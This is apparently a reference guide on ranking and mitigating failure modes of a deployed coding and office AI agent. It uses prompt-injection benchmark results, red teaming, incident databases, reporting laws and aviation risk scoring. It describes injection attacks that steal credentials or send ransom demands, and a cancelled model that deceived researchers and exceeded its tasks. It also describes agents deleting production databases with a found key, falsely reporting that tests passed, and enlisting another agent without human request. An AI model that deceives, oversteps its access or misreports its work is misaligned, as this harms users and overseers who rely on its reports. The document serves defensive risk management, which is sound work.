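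The average success rate over five of the attacker's tasks was 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. Success rates for individual tasks varied widely. Running a malicious script worked often and could enable almost any other attack. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often, but CAISI warned that a low success rate was no reason to ignore it.

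The average also depends on which tasks the testers include, so it can change even when the agent is equally safe. If CAISI had added a sixth, harmless task that always worked, the average would have risen from 57% to 64%. If that task had never worked, the average would have dropped to 47.5%.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, all of them would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. So the attacks ranged from those that hardly ever worked to those that worked nearly every time, and repetition mattered most for those in between. An attack that failed all 25 times could still work as often as about one time in nine, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

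CAISI also found that the model resisted most known attacks, the best of which worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. A company that checks a repair by repeating the old attacks may therefore learn only that those attacks have stopped working.

### Success rates in 2026

Newer models are much harder to hijack, though results still vary widely with the test. Some of the figures Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 came from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public red-teaming competitions. Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks, then chose 1,804 that worked well across several models. Each attack tries to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or destroying files.

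Other figures came from an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. The attacker then had 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against Fable 5.1.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Benchmark, all kinds of task | Success on one attempt | 0.1% |
| Benchmark, all kinds of task | Success within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
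| Benchmark, coding | Success within 15 attempts | 0.3% |
| Benchmark, operating a computer through its screen | Success within 15 attempts | 4.1% |
| Trained attacker, coding | Share of attempts that worked | 9.26% |
| Trained attacker, coding | Share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 78% |

Both 0.3% and 78% are accurate success rates for attacks on coding. Most of the gap comes from how much the attacker knew and how many times it could try. Anthropic calls the conditions of the trained attacker's test deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't usually know the exact setup they are attacking and risk detection each time they fail. But a company whose agent reads bug reports from the public can't rule out an attacker who has time to practise.

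The choice of figure also affects how well safeguards appear to work. With Anthropic's monitors for hidden instructions switched on, the share of successful attempts fell 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%. The number of broken scenarios fell only 42%, from 31 to 18 out of 40, and this is the figure that matters against an attacker who can keep trying.

Even one model's score on one benchmark can change. When Claude Opus 5 launched, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, Anthropic gave 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains the increase. A team that tracked only the success rate might have thought that Opus 5 had become less safe.

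How often attacks succeed depends heavily on where the agent works. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser. The imaginary company's agent does both coding and office work, so the company needs a separate figure for each.

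Other developers' models did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The comparison comes from Anthropic, and the models didn't all run with the same safeguards. Still, a company that chose its model for price might face a far higher rate of successful attacks than the rate measured for Fable 5.1.

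### Cancelling a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

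Observers had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. If OpenAI had averaged its test results, better performance on ordinary tasks could have offset the deception. OpenAI instead applied a minimum standard, much as carmakers review any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 regardless of its other ratings. The model's autonomy, its main selling point, also made its faults more serious, because an agent that exceeds its instructions does more damage when nobody is watching.

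The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release a company wants to make. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts severity ahead of frequency, because a model could fall short of the safety standard through a few alarming incidents or many moderate ones.

### What a red team would find among the six failures

Like a bug bounty, the imaginary company's red team could reveal the credential theft before any criminal tried it and show how often an attempt succeeds, but not how many attempts criminals will make.

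The team would be much less useful for catching wrong file formats. The agent gets the format wrong in 2% of tasks, so in 500 attempts the testers would probably see this about ten times. They would ignore it because they are looking for stolen credentials.

Red teams can do more with rare accidents, because they can set up the conditions that cause them. Confidential emails go to the wrong person in only one task in 50,000. But if many of these mistakes involve two contacts with similar names, testers could fill an address book with such pairs and see the mistake within a day. They could also give the agent code whose tests can't pass and see whether it admits that the tests failed.

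The company can turn the result for emails into a frequency, because its traces show how often the condition arises in ordinary work. If the agent picks the wrong contact one time in 50, and 1,000 tasks a month involve a confidential email and two similar names, the company should expect 20 misdirected emails a month. It can't do the same for the credential theft, because past traces don't show how many attackers there will be next month.

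### Striking attacks and likely ones

Critics object that red teams favour striking attacks over likely ones. A tester who gets an agent to hold its owner's files to ransom has more to show the board than one who finds that the agent confuses two people called Maria. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found it poorly defined. They accept that it can be valuable but argue that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

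The phishing study that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite gives the objection some support. It found that most research on attacking AI systems focuses on sophisticated methods, while real attackers tend to use much simpler ones. Microsoft's advice to start from the harm and to act as ordinary users partly addresses this problem. A company could also reserve some of its testers' time for ordinary tasks, or ask them to record the simplest way to cause each harm as well as the cleverest.

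Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming aims only to prove that a failure is possible, and an unusual attack proves this as well as a common one. This is a reasonable defence of the bias, which causes harm later if a manager treats the list of findings as a list of the most likely failures.

Correcting for the bias can also go too far. The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 happened without an attacker, but it needed several things to go wrong at once. If a tester had described something like it earlier that year, a reviewer could easily have marked it down as contrived.

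## Incident databases

The imaginary company has never seen a credential theft, but other companies have, and public databases collect such cases. A database can show a team that a failure happens outside tests and what harm followed. It doesn't reliably show how often the failure happens, because most failures never reach a database and the ones that do aren't a representative sample.

### How an event gets in

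Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe the route into a database as a funnel in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system failed and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who will report it. The database then has to collect the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

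Many failures never reach an incident database. The sender of a misdirected email may never find out about it, and automatic monitoring doesn't catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Identifying the cause of an incident is also difficult. The leak at Meta could have passed for an engineer's mistake, and at TV4 people may have blamed an agent for a person's mistake.

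*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In half the cases, they hadn't disclosed even the general type of risk before the incident or in their next filing. The rules require companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, which wouldn't include a $10,000 email mistake, so these omissions aren't necessarily breaches.

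These losses multiply across the six stages. Suppose two kinds of failure are equally common. One is dramatic and has a 90% chance of passing each stage, so 53% of cases reach the database. The other is slow and hard to attribute to AI, with a 30% chance at each stage, so only 0.07% reach it. The database would contain 729 dramatic cases for every slow one.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, incident databases are most likely to record events that are sudden, new and obviously caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. A chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media is a typical example. The databases are least likely to record a case like a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone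 has identified the problem.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the press to miss technical failures that kill nobody, which include most coding agent errors. They also note that an incident can take months to appear in a database.

### Two databases and a severity tracker

People submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, so its contents depend heavily on what those people read. The OECD's monitor is automated. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models pick out incidents and hazards from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. The MIT tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of events in the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own.

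| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submitted reports | News articles | AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies events | Human editors | Language models | A language model |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,600 incidents |
| Near misses | Some | As hazards, if the press reports them | Those in its source |

The OECD's monitor can count the same event more than once, so its larger total doesn't mean that it has found six times as many separate events. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become new events. If a company deletes a customer's data in March and the customer sues in June, the monitor may count two incidents. The AI Incident Database would attach the lawsuit to the original incident.

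The gap between the databases also varies by subject. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database, a ratio of 24 to 1. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers removed duplicates, but ranking harms to children against other harms by count could give different results in each database.

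Even careful editors can't always tell what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. If it is recorded as one, it adds as much to the total as the deletion of a single database.

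The editors' rules exclude most of the imaginary company's failures. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and whether it went beyond ordinary inconvenience. Wrong file formats and unfinished tasks would not count as harm. A false test report would probably count as a product error unless it led to something bad. A researcher's demonstration of credential theft would be an "issue", the guide's term for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The deleted database would qualify as an incident, and the misdirected email might too if anyone reported it.

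The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of each incident on 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced an earlier version with ten kinds of harm, doesn't treat the levels as equivalent across categories. An incident rated 4 for financial loss isn't necessarily as bad as one rated 4 for loss of privacy, so the ratings aren't enough to decide whether to fix the deletions or the emails.

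The ratings are also rough. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, and MIT's later pilot found that humans often disagree with each other too. Because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it misses harm that builds up over many small events.

### What a count mixes together

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets recorded:

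recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share recorded

In a year, the imaginary company permanently deletes six databases and sends 240 confidential emails to the wrong people. If a public incident database recorded half the deletions but only one in 1,000 of the misdirected emails, it would gain three deletions a year and about one email every four years. Deletions would look 12.5 times as common as misdirected emails, when the emails are 40 times as common.

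A rising count is just as ambiguous. If companies gave agents twice as many tasks and journalists became twice as likely to report a deletion, recorded deletions would quadruple even if agents caused no more deletions per task. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This is a sensible way to study media attention, but a theme's share can grow without any increase in harm.

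Better data exist for self-driving cars. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the industry publishes estimates of the miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues use 537 reported crashes and about 57 million miles for 2024, which is roughly nine crashes per million miles. Some crashes may be counted twice, since two companies may report the same one. But nobody can calculate even a rough equivalent for AI agents from public data.

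### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use incident data despite these gaps. The analyst starts with a question in a fixed form: how many harmful events occur in a given time among a given group of subjects with a given opportunity for harm? The imaginary company might ask, "Among the agent's tasks that can reach a live database, how many permanently delete data each month?"

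The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements, such as a regulator's crash records, are best. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and user numbers, or asks experts for a range. If the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate and doesn't treat the missing data as evidence that nothing happened.

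Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together put the problem in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or nearly flat, the problem is unclassifiable.

Comparing a database's counts from two periods can show how a harm is changing even if the database misses most cases. If it always misses 99% of them, a doubling in its count still reflects a doubling in the harm. The comparison becomes unreliable if the share of cases recorded changes, for example because a lawsuit has drawn reporters to the subject.

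The categories don't rank problems by size. If the database deletions were "mitigating" but still cost $500,000 a month, they would deserve attention before an "escalating" problem that cost $40,000. Mengesha and colleagues likewise advise reading each category alongside the estimates behind it.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example is the number of conversations each year in which an American talks to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

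Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for incidents that fully matched the question. It found two in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The model also estimated how many harmful conversations each incident covered, for a total of two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Six of the 12 incidents in 2025 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three were safety tests. The other three were broader reports, two of which account for almost all of the estimated harm. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters. The number of incidents rose sixfold, but the estimated harm rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because those two reports covered so many people.

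The OECD monitor contained 77 full matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all American chatbot users, a group they estimated had grown from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's test results, they also estimated that the chatbot responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

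| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled while the share of bad responses nearly halved, so the problem counts as "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more bad responses than the year before. When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, "mitigating" got a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

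The estimated improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so dividing the harm by the number of conversations just gives that share again. If OpenAI's tests don't reflect real conversations, or if other chatbots improved less, the conclusion could be wrong. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, and some companion apps popular with teenagers may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

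The estimate also gives every bad response the same weight, whether it failed to suggest a helpline or contributed to a death.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to classify. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. The imaginary company has the same difficulty with credential theft.

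### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the existing laws cover only very serious events.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. A provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has occurred, so it generally excludes near misses.

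California's SB 53 applies only to the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

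New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which the imaginary company would have reached only by losing 1,000 databases.

As of December 2026, California's law is in force, but New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. The European timetable is less settled because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Providers should check the current dates before relying on the deadlines above.

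None of the six failures would normally trigger these laws. The imaginary company doesn't develop frontier models, and its coding and office agent probably isn't a high-risk system. Data protection law might apply to a misdirected email containing personal information.

Under the reporting laws, the authorities therefore hear about little besides catastrophes and miss the common, milder failures that error analysis finds. Both methods miss the misdirected emails, which are too rare to be likely to show up in a sample of 100 traces and too mild for the law to require a report.

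The reports won't help other companies much either. California's and New York's laws don't require publication, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers in the EU report to the authorities but not to the public.

### How aviation ranks a near miss

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses involving AI. Aviation has one, along with a method for ranking what it collects. Since January 2021, EU authorities have had to use the European Risk Classification Scheme, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021) traces the scheme's main principles to an earlier method called Event Risk Classification.

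Under the scheme, the assessor identifies the "worst likely accident outcome" and works out how close the event came to it, regardless of how much harm the event did.

A letter indicates severity, from X for a catastrophe that could kill more than 100 people to E for an accident with minor damage to the aircraft or with injuries that are neither fatal nor life-changing. The three letters in between cover life-changing injuries and smaller numbers of deaths.

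To judge how close the event came to an accident, the assessor goes through eight barriers in order, from the design of the aircraft to a last-second recovery and, finally, luck. Each barrier has a weight, such as 5 for design, 3 for a warning system and 1 for a late recovery. The assessor adds up only the weights of the barrier that stopped the accident and the later barriers that would still have worked. The assessor then converts the total to a score from 0 to 9, where 0 means that no barriers were left and the accident happened.

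Suppose two airliners are on course to collide, and an alarm prompts the pilots to turn away. The alarm has a weight of 3. A late recovery or luck could still have prevented the collision, so each adds 1. The total of 5 gives a barrier score of 3, so the event is an X3. If the alarm had failed and the pilots had swerved at the last second, the total would be 2 and the event would be an X1.

Each combination also has a numerical value, which drops by a factor of ten with every extra point on the barrier score. An X0 is worth 1,000,000, an X1 100,000 and an X3 1,000. A fall that causes a minor injury is an E0, worth 1,000. The last-second swerve hurt nobody, but its value is 100 times that of the fall.

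These values avoid a problem with the risk priority number, which fits very large differences into ten steps. But they still depend on judgment, because an assessor may have to assume that a barrier would have worked. The regulation also contains no evidence that each extra point makes an accident ten times less likely.

### The deletion that a permission stopped

Suppose the imaginary company's agent is cleaning up a test system and sends a command to delete the live database. The agent's account lacks permission, so the command fails. The agent reports the error and finishes the job another way. The user is happy, and a reviewer who checks only the result will mark the trace as a pass.

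The company can adapt the aviation method by substituting its own barriers. The worst likely outcome is the permanent loss of the database, which would cost $1,000,000. The agent's instructions and the separation between the test and live systems had already failed, so they don't count toward the score. The table below uses invented weights of 3 each for the permission and for a backup that the agent can't reach, and 1 for luck. It converts weights to scores using the European conversion and divides the $1,000,000 by ten for each point.

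| What stopped the deletion | What else would have saved the data | Total weight | Barrier score | Value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permission | Backup | 6 | 3 | $1,000 |
| Permission | Nothing | 3 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Luck: the password had expired that morning | Nothing | 1 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 |

In every row but the last, the database survives and the user notices nothing. But the case with the expired password deserves a much faster response than the case where a second copy backs up the permission. The team shouldn't also lower the severity because a backup exists, since that would count the backup twice.

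The values are for deciding which near miss to investigate first. Adding them to the company's monthly losses would count some losses twice, because the expected loss from deletions already includes the times when the barriers fail.

Recording attempts also gives the team more to learn from. In the earlier example, the agent tried to delete a database once a month on average, and a person stopped half the attempts. In a given month, there is about a 63% chance of at least one attempt and about a 39% chance of at least one completed deletion.

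A public database would probably never include the blocked command. Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot would qualify, but a robot detecting the fault and shutting itself down usually wouldn't. A permission built into the agent's setup looks more like the robot's own shutdown. The rule makes sense for a public archive, which would otherwise fill up with reports of safeguards working as intended, but a company that wants to know how often it depends on those safeguards has to keep its own record.

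### What to keep in an internal log

Public accounts of an AI failure can leave out its cause. The EchoLeak flaw let an attacker make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public information doesn't explain why the agent obeyed. It may have mistaken the attacker's text for a request from the user, or recognized the text as malicious and complied anyway. Those faults could need different fixes, and investigators would need the agent's logs to tell them apart.

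Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, for each task, the full inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. These include the instructions, any web pages or emails the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with timestamps. The written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

The log should record every action the agent attempted with a tool, whether or not it succeeded. Otherwise it would omit the blocked deletion. It should also show how the agent got access, for example through the user's password or an account of its own. At PocketOS, an entry like this could have shown that the agent was using a key from an unrelated file. Recording the tool's state before and after each action would help the team judge which barriers remained, such as a usable backup.

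Each entry also needs the exact version of the model and the surrounding software, with a history of changes. If blocked deletions double in a week, the team can check whether an update came before the increase.

Ezell and colleagues designed their list for investigating individual incidents. Ranking failures also requires data on exposure, so the imaginary company should record how many tasks it ran each day, how many of them involved email, and how many could reach a live database.

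Full logs contain private messages and trade secrets, so a company can't keep them all forever. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard storage period, with longer periods for riskier work such as financial decisions, and cite Anthropic's default of 30 days as an example. Thirty days would be too short for a company that loses a database every two months and may not learn of a misdirected email until much later. The daily totals take up almost no space and contain little information about anyone, so the company can keep them permanently, along with the full traces of every serious failure and near miss.

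## Combining the rankings for one deployed agent

The table puts the imaginary company's six failures side by side. The numbers are ranks, with 1 as the most urgent.

| Failure mode | Count | Expected loss | RPN | Bounty | Red-team triage | Incident database |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Wrong file format | 1 | 5 | 5 | Out of scope | Ignored | Excluded |
| Unfinished task | 2 | 4 | 6 | Out of scope | Ignored | Excluded |
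| False report that tests passed | 3 | 3 | 1 | Probably out of scope | Found only if testers set it up | Excluded unless it leads to harm |
| Confidential email to the wrong person | 4 | 2 | 2 | Perhaps eligible, hard to reproduce | Repair, if testers set it up | Included if somebody reports it |
| Unrecoverable deletion of a production database | 5 | 1 | 4 | Perhaps eligible, probably no outside reporter | Block | Included if somebody reports it |
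| Credential theft by prompt injection | no cases | unknown | 3 | Eligible if reproducible | Block | An "issue" until it harms someone |

### Why the rankings disagree

Database deletion ranks last by count, because a count gives every failure the same weight. It ranks first by expected loss, because each deletion costs $1,000,000. The RPN includes severity, but on a scale of only ten steps, so deletions rank below false test reports, which are far more common and harder to notice.

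Credential theft has no rank in the first two columns because both are based on cases, and the company has no cases of it. An FMEA lets the team enter a guess instead. A bounty or a red team can provide better evidence than a guess, since somebody carries out the attack and shows that it works.

Wrong file formats rank first only when failures are ranked by count. Every other scheme depends on harm in some way, and $2 of harm is too little to rank a failure high.

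The misdirected emails may be the hardest of the six to get fixed, despite ranking second twice. Those ranks depend on the company knowing that it sends 20 a month, but a small sample of traces or a bounty would probably miss the emails. Somebody would have to look for them, for instance by checking the recipients in the log of sent mail.

Averaging the three numerical ranks is a poor way to settle the disagreement. It would put false test reports first, misdirected emails second and deletions third, even though deletions cost more than the other two combined. Averaging repeats the RPN's mistake of treating ranks as amounts, and it lets the count influence the assessment of severity, which the count doesn't measure.

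### Where expected loss goes wrong

Expected loss is the most useful of the three numerical rankings for known failures, but it is misleading when a few events make up most of the total.

In the earlier breakdown, nine deletions in ten cost $200,000 and the tenth costs $8,200,000. At one deletion every two months, the expensive kind happens about once in 20 months, so the company has a 55% chance of going a year without one. In such a year, its recorded losses from deletions would average about $90,000 a month. Deletions would then rank third, below misdirected emails and false test reports, even though their true expected loss is $500,000 a month. A team that carefully calculated expected loss from a full year of its own data would therefore be more likely than not to get the order wrong.

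The other problem is that one loss could end the company, while an average over many months assumes that the company survives them all. Suppose it has $5,000,000 in reserve and can choose between two repairs. One halves the number of deletions that cost $8,200,000 each, which saves $205,000 a month on average. The other stops every misdirected email, which saves $200,000. The two repairs reduce expected loss by nearly the same amount, but the first raises the chance of getting through the year without a ruinous deletion from 55% to 74%, and the second doesn't change it.

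How much this matters depends on who bears the loss. A company with $500 million in reserve could absorb the same deletion, so it could rank it by expected loss without much danger if it estimated the frequency accurately.

### A procedure with two queues

Other industries already handle their worst events separately. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks.

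The following procedure applies that idea to a single agent. It is this reference's own proposal, and it is untested.

1. Record the count, exposure, severity and detection of each failure mode in separate fields, and don't merge them into one score.
2. Write down the worst credible outcome. If nobody could undo it and it would cost at least $1,000,000, or if the company might not survive it, put the failure in a severe queue, whatever its count.
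3. Put everything else in an ordinary queue and rank it by expected loss removed per hour of work.
4. In the severe queue, look first for a way to limit what the agent can do. Try to lower its error rate only after that.
5. Reserve some hours every month to search for failures that aren't on the list.

Separate fields let the team update one fact without guessing at the others, which it couldn't do with an RPN of 120. For deletions, the company might record one attempt a month, 50,000 tasks that could reach a live database, an average loss of $1,000,000 and a worst credible loss of $8,200,000. Under detection, it would record that a person stops half the attempts. If the company gives the agent access to live databases in twice as many tasks, the team changes only the exposure field and expects twice as many deletions.

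The detection field should also include the share of completed failures that the company notices. If the company notices only one misdirected email in four, it will record five a month and a loss of $50,000. Dividing the recorded count by the share noticed gives the actual number, 20 a month.

The $1,000,000 floor keeps minor irreversible failures, such as sending an email with a spelling mistake, out of the severe queue. Misdirected emails stay in the ordinary queue as long as the agent can attach only single documents. If it could attach the whole customer database, they would move to the severe queue.

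The other schemes supply the information for the fields. Error analysis provides the counts, and an FMEA suggests failures that haven't happened yet. Bounties and red teams show which of those failures are possible, and incident databases show which failures have already happened elsewhere.

### Loss removed per hour of work

The ordinary queue depends on the cost of the repair as well as the cost of the failure:

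loss removed per hour = expected monthly loss × share the repair removes ÷ hours of work

Suppose a 10-hour repair would remove 90% of the losses from wrong file formats, saving $36,000 a month, or $3,600 for each hour of work. An 80-hour change to the agent's permissions would remove 95% of the losses from deleted databases, saving $475,000 a month, or about $5,940 for each hour of work.

We can check that the fix with the higher figure should go first by assuming one engineer who works 160 hours a month. Repairing the format first delays the permission change by 10 hours, a sixteenth of a month, which costs about $29,700. Changing the permissions first delays the format repair by half a month, which costs $18,000. Starting with the permissions therefore saves about $11,700.

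The permission change would no longer rank first if it took more than about 132 hours. This is one reason to keep deletions in a separate queue. Otherwise, if the worst failure were hard to fix, a series of easier repairs could be done before it.

Here is the ordinary queue, with invented repairs.

| Repair | Hours | Share of loss removed | Saved per month | Saved per month for each hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
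| Ask the user to confirm when two contacts have similar names | 30 | 60% | $120,000 | $4,000 |
| Tell the agent which file formats to use and check the result | 10 | 90% | $36,000 | $3,600 |
| Run the tests separately and show the user the outcome | 40 | 80% | $120,000 | $3,000 |
| Divide long tasks into stages | 120 | 50% | $40,000 | $333 |

Wrong file formats have the smallest expected loss of the four failures, but they come second because they are so easy to fix. Teams that rank by count often start with failures like this one, which is sometimes reasonable.

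Estimates of hours are unreliable, and in software they are often off by a factor of two. If the format repair took 20 hours, it would save $1,800 an hour and drop to third. No plausible error would move the last repair above the others, so the team can still be confident about leaving it until the end.

### Limits on what the agent can do

In the severe queue, the company would need years of data to know that it had lowered the agent's error rate. A permission is much easier to check, because an engineer can send the forbidden command from the agent's account to a test database and see whether it fails.

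A limit also keeps working when the model changes. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy head of information security at Anthropic, describes an agent that helped the company's staff respond to problems in its live systems. In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noted that no human had arrived yet, and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix, which it had never done before.

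A person reviewed the fix before it went live, because every code change needed human review, whoever asked for it. Clinton concludes that companies should limit access and actions without relying on assumptions about what today's model can't do. This is only one case, and Anthropic sells the kind of controls he recommends, but the reasoning holds for any agent whose model changes every few months.

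He advises a company worried about losing its production database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools altogether. That isn't enough if the agent can reach the database another way, and Clinton warns that an agent with a browser or a command line could. The agent at PocketOS did so with a key it had found. The imaginary company would therefore have to restrict both the agent's tools and the accounts and keys it can reach.

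The same work helps against credential theft. At Anthropic, the environment in which an agent runs isn't supposed to hold any credential worth stealing. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, the company's office agent, a separate program adds the credential to outgoing requests, and the agent's environment can contact only approved addresses. A hidden instruction might still fool the agent, but the agent would have little to steal and nowhere to send it. The imaginary company could adopt both limits without knowing whether thefts would cost it nothing or $6,000,000 a month.

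Human confirmation works only if it is used sparingly. By the earlier estimate, the company's agent takes 160,000 irreversible actions a month, nearly all of them wanted. Approving them all at ten seconds each would take 444 hours a month, and people would probably stop reading what they approved. The company should require confirmation before the agent deletes live data, but not before it sends a routine email. If the agent both reads web pages and writes email, Clinton suggests letting it create drafts that a person sends.

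Of the two severe failures, the deletions should come first, because they already happen and a person stops only half the attempts. Even after a permission change that removes 95% of them, the company would lose a database about once in 40 months, and a single loss could still be ruinous. Deletions should therefore stay in the severe queue until the company has a backup that the agent can't reach, which would make them less severe.

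### Severity thresholds at AI developers

Companies that build the most advanced models also select some risks by severity before they consider frequency. Most of the policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards.

| Document | What it counts as severe | Where likelihood comes in |
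|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Judging whether safeguards are enough |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* | "Severe" harm, with a lower tier for "significant" harm and no figures for either | Judging the remaining risk, partly from past events |
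| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | Assessing the risk left after safeguards |

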